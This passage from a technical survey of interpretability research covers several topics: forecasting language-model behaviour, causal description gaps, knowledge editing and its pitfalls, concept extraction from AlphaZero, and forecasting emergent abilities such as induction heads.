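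The simulators that Poché and colleagues tested had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they also know more about the tasks, so the shortcut could become more or less common.

### Forecasting without an explanation

Someone who only needs the forecast may not need an explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained networks to predict a language model's behaviour directly. They started with a copy of the model and gave it a single example of the model's reasoning and answer. One version predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer again. Another predicted how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. To get the training values, they ran the original model ten times on each prompt and, for the second task, ten times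 on each shortened version.

The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text, and the forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computing power. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the forecasters had trained on the model's past behaviour. But they did worse when Levy and colleagues removed the reasoning from their input, so the reasoning must contain information about future behaviour, some of which the two larger models missed.

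Other results also favour direct prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, without explaining why. The models performed nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on investigations they hadn't trained on, whereas training them to write explanations had mixed results. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that an observer trained on similar prediction questions was about as good as a much larger model that read the transcript at telling whether a model had behaved in a certain way. They scored 0.823 and 0.822, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

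A trained forecaster is itself a neural network that nobody understands, so a user can't read its reasons and judge whether they still apply in a new situation. When Levy and colleagues moved their forecasters to a kind of problem that wasn't in the training data, they trained them on the new problems for up to 600 more steps. A user can easily do the same if she can run the model on many examples of the new problem, but not if the situation hasn't happened yet and she can't imitate it in a test. She would then have to rely on a forecaster trained on other situations, or on an explanation that identifies a cause that will still affect the model's behaviour, perhaps a causal variable inside the network.

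## When do prediction, compression and control come apart?

Someone can know exactly how a system behaves when left alone and still not know what will happen if she changes a part of it. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures this missing information in bits.

### Systems that look the same until someone intervenes

Take a causal model $M$ with $n$ variables, each 0 or 1. Let $\mathrm{Obs}(M)$ be the probability of every combination of values in ordinary runs, and let $\mathrm{Int}(M)$ be the same probabilities after each possible intervention on a single variable. The causal description gap is

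$$K\big(\mathrm{Int}(M) \mid \mathrm{Obs}(M),\, n\big),$$

where $K(a \mid b)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $a$ when given $b$. If one general program can work out the effects of interventions from ordinary behaviour, the gap is a small constant.

Emadi's simplest example is a family of trees. One variable, the root, is a fair coin flip, and each other variable copies its parent. In ordinary runs the variables are therefore all 0 or all 1, with equal probability, whatever the shape of the tree. Suppose there are three variables, A, B and C, and someone forces B to 0. If B copies A and C copies B, C becomes 0 too, while A is still a coin flip. If B and C both copy A, the intervention doesn't affect C. In general, forcing a variable to 0 also forces all its descendants to 0, and a list of every variable's descendants is enough to reconstruct the tree.

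With $n$ labelled variables there are $n^{n-1}$ possible trees. For three variables there are 9, so identifying the right one takes about 3.2 bits ($\log_2 9$), and for 100 variables it takes about 658 bits. A single sentence still describes the observations completely, and no amount of observational data helps choose between the trees.

The gap can grow with the square of the number of variables. Emadi's second family has a coin, $m$ variables that copy it (the switches), and another $m$ variables that depend on the coin and some of the switches (the lamps). A lamp is on if the coin shows 1 and every switch wired to it is on. In ordinary runs, the switches and lamps are all on or all off. If someone turns one switch off, the lamps wired to it go out and the others still follow the coin. Each of the $m^2$ possible wires may or may not exist, so describing the wiring takes $m^2$ bits. For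 50 switches and 50 lamps that is 2,500 bits, nearly four times as many as for a tree of the same size. Finding the wiring by experiment takes 50 interventions in the worst case, even if each one gives the exact resulting probabilities.

Emadi designed these families so that their members look alike in ordinary runs. The gap shrinks to a constant if the researcher knows each variable's direct causes, the variables' sources of noise are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. She can then learn how a variable responds to its direct causes by looking at runs in which those causes take each combination of values. She can't do this with the lamps, because the coin never shows 1 while a switch is off. Even with a complete wiring diagram, she can't work out what a lamp would do in that case unless she already knows the rule the lamps follow.

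If she doesn't know the graph, but every combination of values occurs and every statistical independence in the data reflects the graph, the gap is at most about $\log_2(n!)$ bits for $n$ variables, or 525 bits for 100. Hidden common causes can leave $n/2$ bits missing even when she knows the graph of the observed variables.

Emadi mentions language models only briefly, suggesting that the results give one reason why training a model to predict observations need not teach it to predict the effects of interventions. But the results are no obstacle to someone who has a network's weights. The weights specify how every unit responds to every possible input, including combinations that never occur in ordinary runs, so a short program can carry out any intervention Emadi describes. An engineer can also resolve another of Emadi's gaps, which remains even after every possible intervention. Suppose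 one system's output is a coin flip that ignores the input, and a second system reverses the flip whenever the input is 1. Forcing the input to 0 or 1 leaves the output at 50–50 in both systems. They differ only in whether a particular output would have changed if the input had been different. Although nobody can rerun a patient's life to answer such a question, an engineer can rerun a network with the same random numbers and a different input.

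The gap matters for people who don't have the weights, such as users of a commercial chatbot, and for explanations that researchers build only from records of ordinary runs. Someone reading such an explanation is like the person watching the tree. The four-bit equality circuit is a small example, because its table of inputs and outputs doesn't determine which of three possible pairings is correct, leaving 1.6 bits undecided.

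### When compression finds causes

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) describes conditions under which compression can find causal structure, even though a short description of ordinary behaviour can omit all of it. The data come from several environments that share most of their mechanisms, so a program that compresses all the data together can store each shared mechanism once and reuse it.

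One of their examples involves data on health and sleep from different countries. Suppose both are yes-or-no variables and good health makes good sleep more likely to the same degree everywhere, but the share of healthy people varies. For ten countries, a program that predicts sleep from health needs 12 numbers, ten for the shares of healthy people and two for how sleep depends on health. A program that predicts health from sleep needs 30, ten for the shares of good sleepers and two more for each country, because the chance that a good sleeper is healthy depends on how common good health is there. With data from only one country, both programs need three numbers, so compression gives no reason to prefer either.

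Wendong and colleagues assume a particular class of programs, made of reusable conditional probabilities, and a particular way of measuring a program's length, but they don't assume that anyone knows what changed between the environments. They say that one variable "algorithmically causes" another if the shortest program predicts the second from the first and not the reverse. This is a property of the chosen program and, they emphasise, not of the data's distribution. It also may not match the effects of interventions. If the countries happened to differ in a way that kept the chance of health given sleep constant, the method would identify sleep as the algorithmic cause of health, even if health were the real cause of sleep.

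This is consistent with Emadi's result. The shortest description of the tree's ordinary behaviour is "flip one coin and write the result 100 times", which doesn't include the tree. If the data also include an intervention on each variable, a description has to cover the effect of each intervention on the 99 other variables. Listing these effects separately takes 9,900 bits, whereas the tree takes 658 and implies all of them. Compressing the data recovers the causal structure here because the data include the effects of interventions.

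Wendong and colleagues hypothesize that something similar may explain how language models learn about causes from text, since text describes many situations governed by the same laws. But one of their own examples gives a reason for caution. In it, two models compute the same function in two contexts. One stores the function once and reuses it, while the other computes everything with a single complicated network. Their predictions are identical, so ordinary training, which scores only predictions, doesn't favor the first. A researcher who finds a short description with a reusable part therefore can't assume that the network has that part.

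### Forecasting mistakes from causal variables

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a causal explanation helps with forecasting. It uses variables that earlier researchers had identified in language models to predict whether a model would answer an unfamiliar kind of prompt correctly. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and following an instruction.

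They call their main method counterfactual simulation, although it is different from the test of that name in which a person or model reads an explanation. It works as follows:

1. On familiar prompts, the researcher uses distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds a causal variable.
2. She runs the model on the new prompt and records the variable's value there.
3. She inserts that value into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
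4. She counts how often the model then gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. The more often it does, the more likely it is that the answer to the new prompt was correct.

In the name task, for instance, the variable records whether the correct name comes first or second. If its value on the new prompt is "first", inserting that value while the model processes a familiar sentence should make the model choose the first name in that sentence. If the effect is unreliable, the model probably didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt.

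The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. The researcher trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the activations, and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast. An activation that lies between two values, or far from all of them, suggests a wrong answer.

To create out-of-distribution prompts, Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as the language, the wording or the currency format. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. The score was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast 1. On these prompts, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods and did best in eight of the ten settings. The price task shows how much the unfamiliar prompts matter:

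| Forecasting method | Familiar prompts | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in the first tokens of its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe for correctness, last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe for correctness, causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing first tokens | 0.790 | 0.624 |
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing whole answers | 0.907 | 0.856 |

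Someone who tested only on familiar prompts would choose one of the two probes to predict correctness, but both do much worse on the new prompts. One of these probes reads the causal variables themselves, so reading the right variables is not enough to prevent the drop. Counterfactual simulation is no better than the model's own confidence when it compares only the first tokens. The version that does well requires someone to specify how to recognise an answer in the model's output.

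Elsewhere the advantage varied widely. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 when the names were in a different language, compared with 0.767 for the best earlier method, but the scores were 0.810 and 0.770 with distracting text added to the multiple-choice questions. The 13.84% figure also doesn't apply to value probing, which was often worse than simpler methods. When the factual prompts began with different worked examples, value probing scored 0.652 and a probe on the last token scored 0.858.

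These forecasts only cover whether an answer is right, so an auditor can't use them to predict how the model will respond to a request that has no correct answer. The method also requires that someone has already found a causal variable, and that the task stays the same while its surface details change. For the multiple-choice questions, the only usable mechanism was the one for choosing among options, since questions about law and algebra have little else in common. On familiar questions of this kind, the model's own confidence predicted correctness slightly better than the method did.

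Half the answers in each test set were wrong, which is unlike ordinary use. In one setting, the model was right 96% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers in that setting, a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones would catch 32 of the 40 mistakes but also flag 192 correct answers.

Even so, this is good evidence that causal explanations can help with forecasting. Many features of the activations predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but the few that also did so on unfamiliar prompts mostly had a causal effect on the answer. Variables with a higher IIA generally gave better forecasts, though some in early layers had a high IIA and still forecast badly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. For example, if a model always identifies the two prices correctly but sometimes compares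 them wrongly, the variable that stores a price affects the answer but doesn't help predict mistakes.

### Neuron explanations that failed causal tests

Most of the opposite cases come from 2023. That year, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions, such as "days of the week", of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to simulate the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two tests to 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

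In the first test, which was observational, the neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. For example, the "days of the week" neuron was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores did not do better on the test.

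The scores were misleading because OpenAI calculated each one from only ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron's description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". Half the description is wrong, but the score will reflect this only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this happening is about 0.5%.

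The second test used interventions. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If certain neurons represent locations, giving them the values they take on a prompt about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. Huang and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations. They swapped the values of the neurons whose descriptions best fitted the concept, and for comparison they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. Swapping the described neurons usually had no more effect than swapping random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there the effect was far smaller than that of the best alternative.

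That alternative shows that recorded activations can usefully guide interventions. It ranked neurons by how strongly their activity was associated with the concept in the test prompts, without using any descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The descriptions failed as a guide to control at least partly because they were poor predictions. An engineer would still need to change hundreds of neurons to change a behaviour, since a single neuron was not enough in any of the tasks tested.

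Huang and colleagues recommended studying groups of neurons and writing explanations in a more exact language than English. By 2026, researchers had better units, but their results were mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit worked, but the activation descriptions that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve forecasts.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that knowing where a language model stores a fact didn't help with changing it. They studied causal tracing, a method that locates facts by intervention. A model might give "Seattle" a probability of 92% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability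 comes back. Layers that bring back a lot of it carry information about the fact.

Earlier researchers had used average causal tracing results to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one weight matrix. For example, ROME could make a model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". ROME's success seemed to confirm the tracing results. Hase and colleagues instead compared tracing with editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had learned. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers people normally edited.

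At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of what the choice of layer explains may be the failures at the last layer. But they also found no useful relationship between tracing results and whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar facts alone. Tracing also explained little about the success of erasing or strengthening a fact, where the fact's location should matter more. Across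 five editing goals and four editing methods, it explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in edit success. It explained the most when the edit was designed to resemble tracing, with the same noise in the input.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Causal tracing would then identify which activations carry the fact in an unedited model, while editing would show which weights can change the answer. Both methods involve interventions, so an explanation can be causal and still describe the wrong intervention. Hase and colleagues tested short factual prompts on two models, neither larger than GPT-J, and they don't rule out that other ways of locating a behaviour might help.

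If editing almost any layer can change the answer, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was in the edited layer. Researchers were still discussing this in 2025, as the title *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) suggests. The deletion tests in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) suggest that the right kind of localisation can sometimes guide an edit.

### Can a swap create the variable it seems to find?

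Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism that could explain why edits work in unexpected places. Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ by way of three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also holds it, but nothing depends on that unit. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

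Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and the correct output, 5. Swapping along a direction that mixes the first two units equally gives the same output. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, so this swap adds 2 to each of the first two units. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, although neither of these units carries the number to the output in ordinary runs. Liu and Chen later planted this kind of dormant pathway in larger models.

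Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use it to choose the other name. An MLP layer sits between them but seemed to contribute little. It has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the name's position in this layer, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then swapped each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders:

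| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP layer's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

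A figure above 100% in the middle column means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Most of the effect of the direction in the MLP layer depended on a part of it that later weights map to zero, as in the small network. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without that part, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a real success for the method.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how a network can represent information, and they argue that the test would reject good explanations. In the small network, the right direction is the third unit, but when they remove the part of it that the output weights ignore and swap along what remains, they get 1.8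 instead of 5.

But this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues restore its length before swapping. The hidden units then become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that restoring the length would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. The misleading direction also passes the corrected test, because only one direction in this network can affect the output and every shortened direction points along it. The network therefore illustrates the problem well, but we can't use it to check whether the test detects the problem.

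Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection about GPT-2. Swapping the direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. In another study, they routinely saw an IIA of about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. A model often spreads a signal over several components, so a component matters if swapping it consistently removes half of the preference for the right name, even if that rarely changes the answer. Swapping three such components together would usually change it.

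The most informative comparison is between the first two rows of the table, which the argument about the small network doesn't affect. Replacing the whole layer's activations slightly strengthened the right answer, while replacing one direction within that layer weakened it considerably. If the layer normally passed on the name's position, replacing all of it should have had a similar effect. An engineer can learn from replacing the one direction what she can do by changing this layer, but the result would mislead her about which part of the model normally carries the position.

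Makelov and colleagues expected such directions in every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model. By 2026, nobody had established how common these directions were, because Liu and Chen's check could detect only some kinds of dormant pathway.

The same argument applies to edits. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction in an MLP layer is nearly equivalent to editing the layer's weights as ROME does. An edit can therefore insert a new fact through a layer that never held the old one, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed almost anywhere. A model's new answer also doesn't show that the old fact is gone. Other researchers had already found that such edits often fail to change the model's answers to logically related questions. An engineer who tested only the edited sentence would miss this failure.

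## What do knowledge extraction, faster models and forecasts of new abilities require?

Someone who wants to learn chess or medicine from a network can't judge an explanation only by whether it matches the network, because the network may be wrong. Her query set consists of questions about the world, such as which move is best or which patients are ill, and an answer is correct only if it matches the facts about chess or medicine.

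*From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes models that accurately predicted the paths of planets but, when probed, turned out not to have learned Newtonian mechanics. A perfect account of such a model would explain its predictions without teaching anyone the law of gravity.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in it that people could learn:

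1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated them.
3. They tried to teach each idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves. They trained this student on some positions that fitted the direction and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the directions.
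4. They eliminated another 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

In the second step, let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The direction $v$ is the solution to

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t,$$

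where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries. Minimising this sum makes most of the entries zero. (A vector of zeros also meets the conditions, so in practice the search has to exclude it.) If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, the inequality points the other way.

Four of the world's best grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

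| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated to the same square. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This exchange leaves White better if Black's pawn has moved, but in a losing position if it hasn't.

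The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 ideas and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but the number of improvements and declines implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported. They also acknowledge that the first puzzles may have prompted the players to look for strange moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied other difficult AlphaZero positions would have helped test this.

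The student networks did have such a comparison. Networks trained on positions chosen for one idea learned that idea faster than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the first group also improved more on random positions, so the chosen positions may have been better training material in general.

### Does the account of the network have to be faithful?

The grandmasters' test measures simulatability, since it compares how well they predict AlphaZero's moves before and after a lesson. It also tests chess knowledge, because AlphaZero's moves are usually good. If AlphaZero were a weak player, the same scores would show that the grandmasters had learned to imitate its mistakes.

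The grandmasters saw positions and moves but no activations, and nobody told them what the ideas were. The directions only determined which puzzles they received, so the lessons would work just as well if a new direction had no effect on AlphaZero's play but still picked out positions with something useful in common. In a longer version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along directions for familiar chess themes, and it solved more puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that their method can find directions that affect AlphaZero's play, but people had already labelled these themes, and the test did not include the new ideas.

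A faithful account can still suggest where to look. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to learn medicine from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and Goodfire expected this to be the main signal. But when its researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to the model's activations, they found that nine features accounted for most of its success, all of them strongly correlated with fragment length.

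Goodfire then tested this idea without Pleiades. It used 11 measurements of fragment length to build a logistic regression, a simple formula that estimates a probability from a weighted sum. The formula had an AUC-ROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study (guessing gives 0.5). Similar formulas scored 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using the types of cell the DNA came from. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so fragment length may not be the better signal.

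Even a strong result might not reflect the disease, and Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could instead reflect how the data were collected. Studying Pleiades more closely wouldn't settle this, because a network can learn either kind of pattern from the same samples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore recommends treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world and testing it with new data or experiments.

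So knowledge extraction doesn't strictly require a faithful account of the network. If Goodfire had misunderstood how Pleiades works, the formula's score on those 25 people would be the same. But a faithful account gives researchers a better chance of choosing a hypothesis worth testing. Goodfire similarly describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage". Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, so someone might have tried them for Alzheimer's without Pleiades, but there were many other signals to try.

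### Cheaper models

An engineer who wants a faster model needs to reproduce only the original's outputs on the inputs she expects in use. She doesn't need to predict the effects of interventions, and nobody has to understand the replacement. For the four-bit equality circuit, any of the three pairings would work, since they use the same number of gates. If she replaces only one part of a network, the new part has to produce values that the later layers can use, but it can calculate them in any way.

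None of the three notions of explanation includes the cost of running the replacement. Compression may seem to, but fewer bits need not mean fewer operations. Suppose a model has 12 layers of equal size, each made up of matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns:

| Change to the model | Weights to store | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|
| Use one layer 12 times | one twelfth | unchanged |
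| Replace each matrix with the product of a 1,000 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 1,000 matrix | one tenth | one tenth |
| Use only a quarter of the weights on each token, choosing them afresh each time | unchanged | about a quarter |

Only the second change reduces both. The third also needs a way to choose the weights that takes little computation. Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model needs only about 2% of its regularly used subcomponents at each position, but this saves no computation unless a method can identify that 2% before the model does the full calculation.

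Goodfire's formula came from studying a mechanism, and it takes much less computation than Pleiades. Pleiades has to process large numbers of DNA fragments with its 7 billion parameters, whereas the formula adds up 11 weighted measurements. But the formula covers only one of Pleiades's uses, and Goodfire tested whether it identified people with Alzheimer's, not whether it agreed with Pleiades. That is the right test for a doctor, but an engineer who needs the same outputs as before would have to compare the two models directly.

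Understanding a mechanism can also shorten training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a task in which each of 16 output bits depends on 3 of 16 input bits. The model's main difficulty was learning which three bits to attend to. When the researchers added the right pattern to the attention scores, the model learned the task almost immediately. They knew the pattern because they had designed the task, whereas ordinary language has no single correct pattern to supply. Faster training also doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the finished model.

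### Why an account of the finished network is not enough

For forecasts of new abilities, the query set covers what a network will be able to do after more training, perhaps on different data. Geiger and colleagues argue that knowing which algorithm the network implements is not enough to answer such questions. Causal abstraction relates an algorithm to the network as it is now, but training changes the network, and the result depends on how it learns. The explanation therefore has to be a causal account of the system over time, including its method of learning.

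Two tiny networks illustrate the problem. Each multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second weight. The weights are 1 and 1 in the first network, and 0.1 and 10 in the second. Both networks return their input unchanged, and the same causal model describes both perfectly, apart from the scale of the intermediate value.

Each network is now trained for one step of gradient descent to output 2 when the input is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.001. The first network's output rises from 1 to about 1.002, and the second's rises from 1 to about 1.100. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so the weight of 10 causes a large change in the weight of 0.1. Someone who knew only the shared algorithm could not have predicted that one network would learn 50 times as fast.

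Geiger and colleagues suggest that description length may help here, because both people and neural networks tend to favour short descriptions when they learn. Description length could indicate which solution a network will eventually find, but not when it will find it.

### Progress before a sudden change

Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly start getting the new ones right. This is called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in transformers that learned addition with wrap-around, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The trained networks represent numbers as rotations, so adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then the other, and a full turn returns to the start.

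Once they knew this algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. They found that the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general algorithm while still relying on memory, and finally removed the memorised part. The sudden improvement came late in this gradual process.

Such a quantity, which changes more smoothly than accuracy, is called a progress measure. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) credits Barak and colleagues with introducing the idea to the study of grokking in 2022. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. They can help forecast the same ability in another training run, but not its first appearance, because nobody has the measure yet. *Two Speeds of Learning* offers measures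 that require no analysis of the task but are harder to interpret.

Probes for familiar concepts may not give much warning either. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly at around the same time as many human chess concepts became readable from its activations.

An account of why grokking happens can go beyond tracking it and predict the effect of a change in training, as Geiger and colleagues think an account of learning should. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. Training often includes weight decay, a pressure to keep weights small, which favours whichever circuit can produce the right answers with smaller weights. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows. Varma and colleagues therefore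 predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if they continued training it on far fewer examples, and experiments confirmed this.

### Forecasts for language models

Researchers have made the most progress on induction heads. These are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Dr" was followed by "Okafor" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr". Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of training tokens a model needs before these heads form:

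$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in each training step and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, across models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

This forecast uses no information about the network's internals, not even its size. But the formula can't predict whether the heads will form. They never formed when texts were 16 tokens or shorter, although the formula still gives a number. The formula also gives the same answer for every run with the same settings.

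Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between runs. An induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, because the model has to record which word came before "Okafor" to find it again. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points, and used the appearance of the earlier head as a warning sign. It appeared a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training time, before the model could reliably continue repeated sequences. The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

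The alarm also has to stay silent when the ability isn't coming. Howe tested this by training models that could not learn induction, for example by removing all repetition from their data. There were no false alarms until Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The alarm then went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour at the same time.

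The warning time also depended on the training method. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps would have failed. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the alarm went off. Howe fixed a range around this ratio in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, where all five runs fell within the range. Nobody knows why the ratio is so stable.

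Howe says this doesn't yet work for the largest models. Most abilities that worry AI companies have no known precursor, and a company that trains its largest model only once has no comparison runs in which the ability cannot form.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for what was missing just before an ability appeared. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model. The same ability could appear at very different times, or never appear in some of the smaller models. For several simple tasks, they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved version that could do the task into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good causal evidence about what changed, but the method requires a later version that already has the ability.

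In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 91 simple tasks to study the order in which models gain abilities. The order was similar across models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. A model that has just learned to copy text will therefore probably learn to change the text's case before it learns to translate. Models usually learned tasks that combine two skills no earlier than either skill, but 22 of the 76 cases were exceptions.

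Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without testing the model on that task. They represented each task by the activations it produces, then estimated the missing accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar activations. These estimates explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But they took the activations only from prompts that the model answered correctly, and used the other tasks' results from the same point in training. The method can therefore estimate a model's past accuracy on a task it can already do. To forecast a new ability, they would need to represent a task that the model can't yet do and predict the other tasks' future results.
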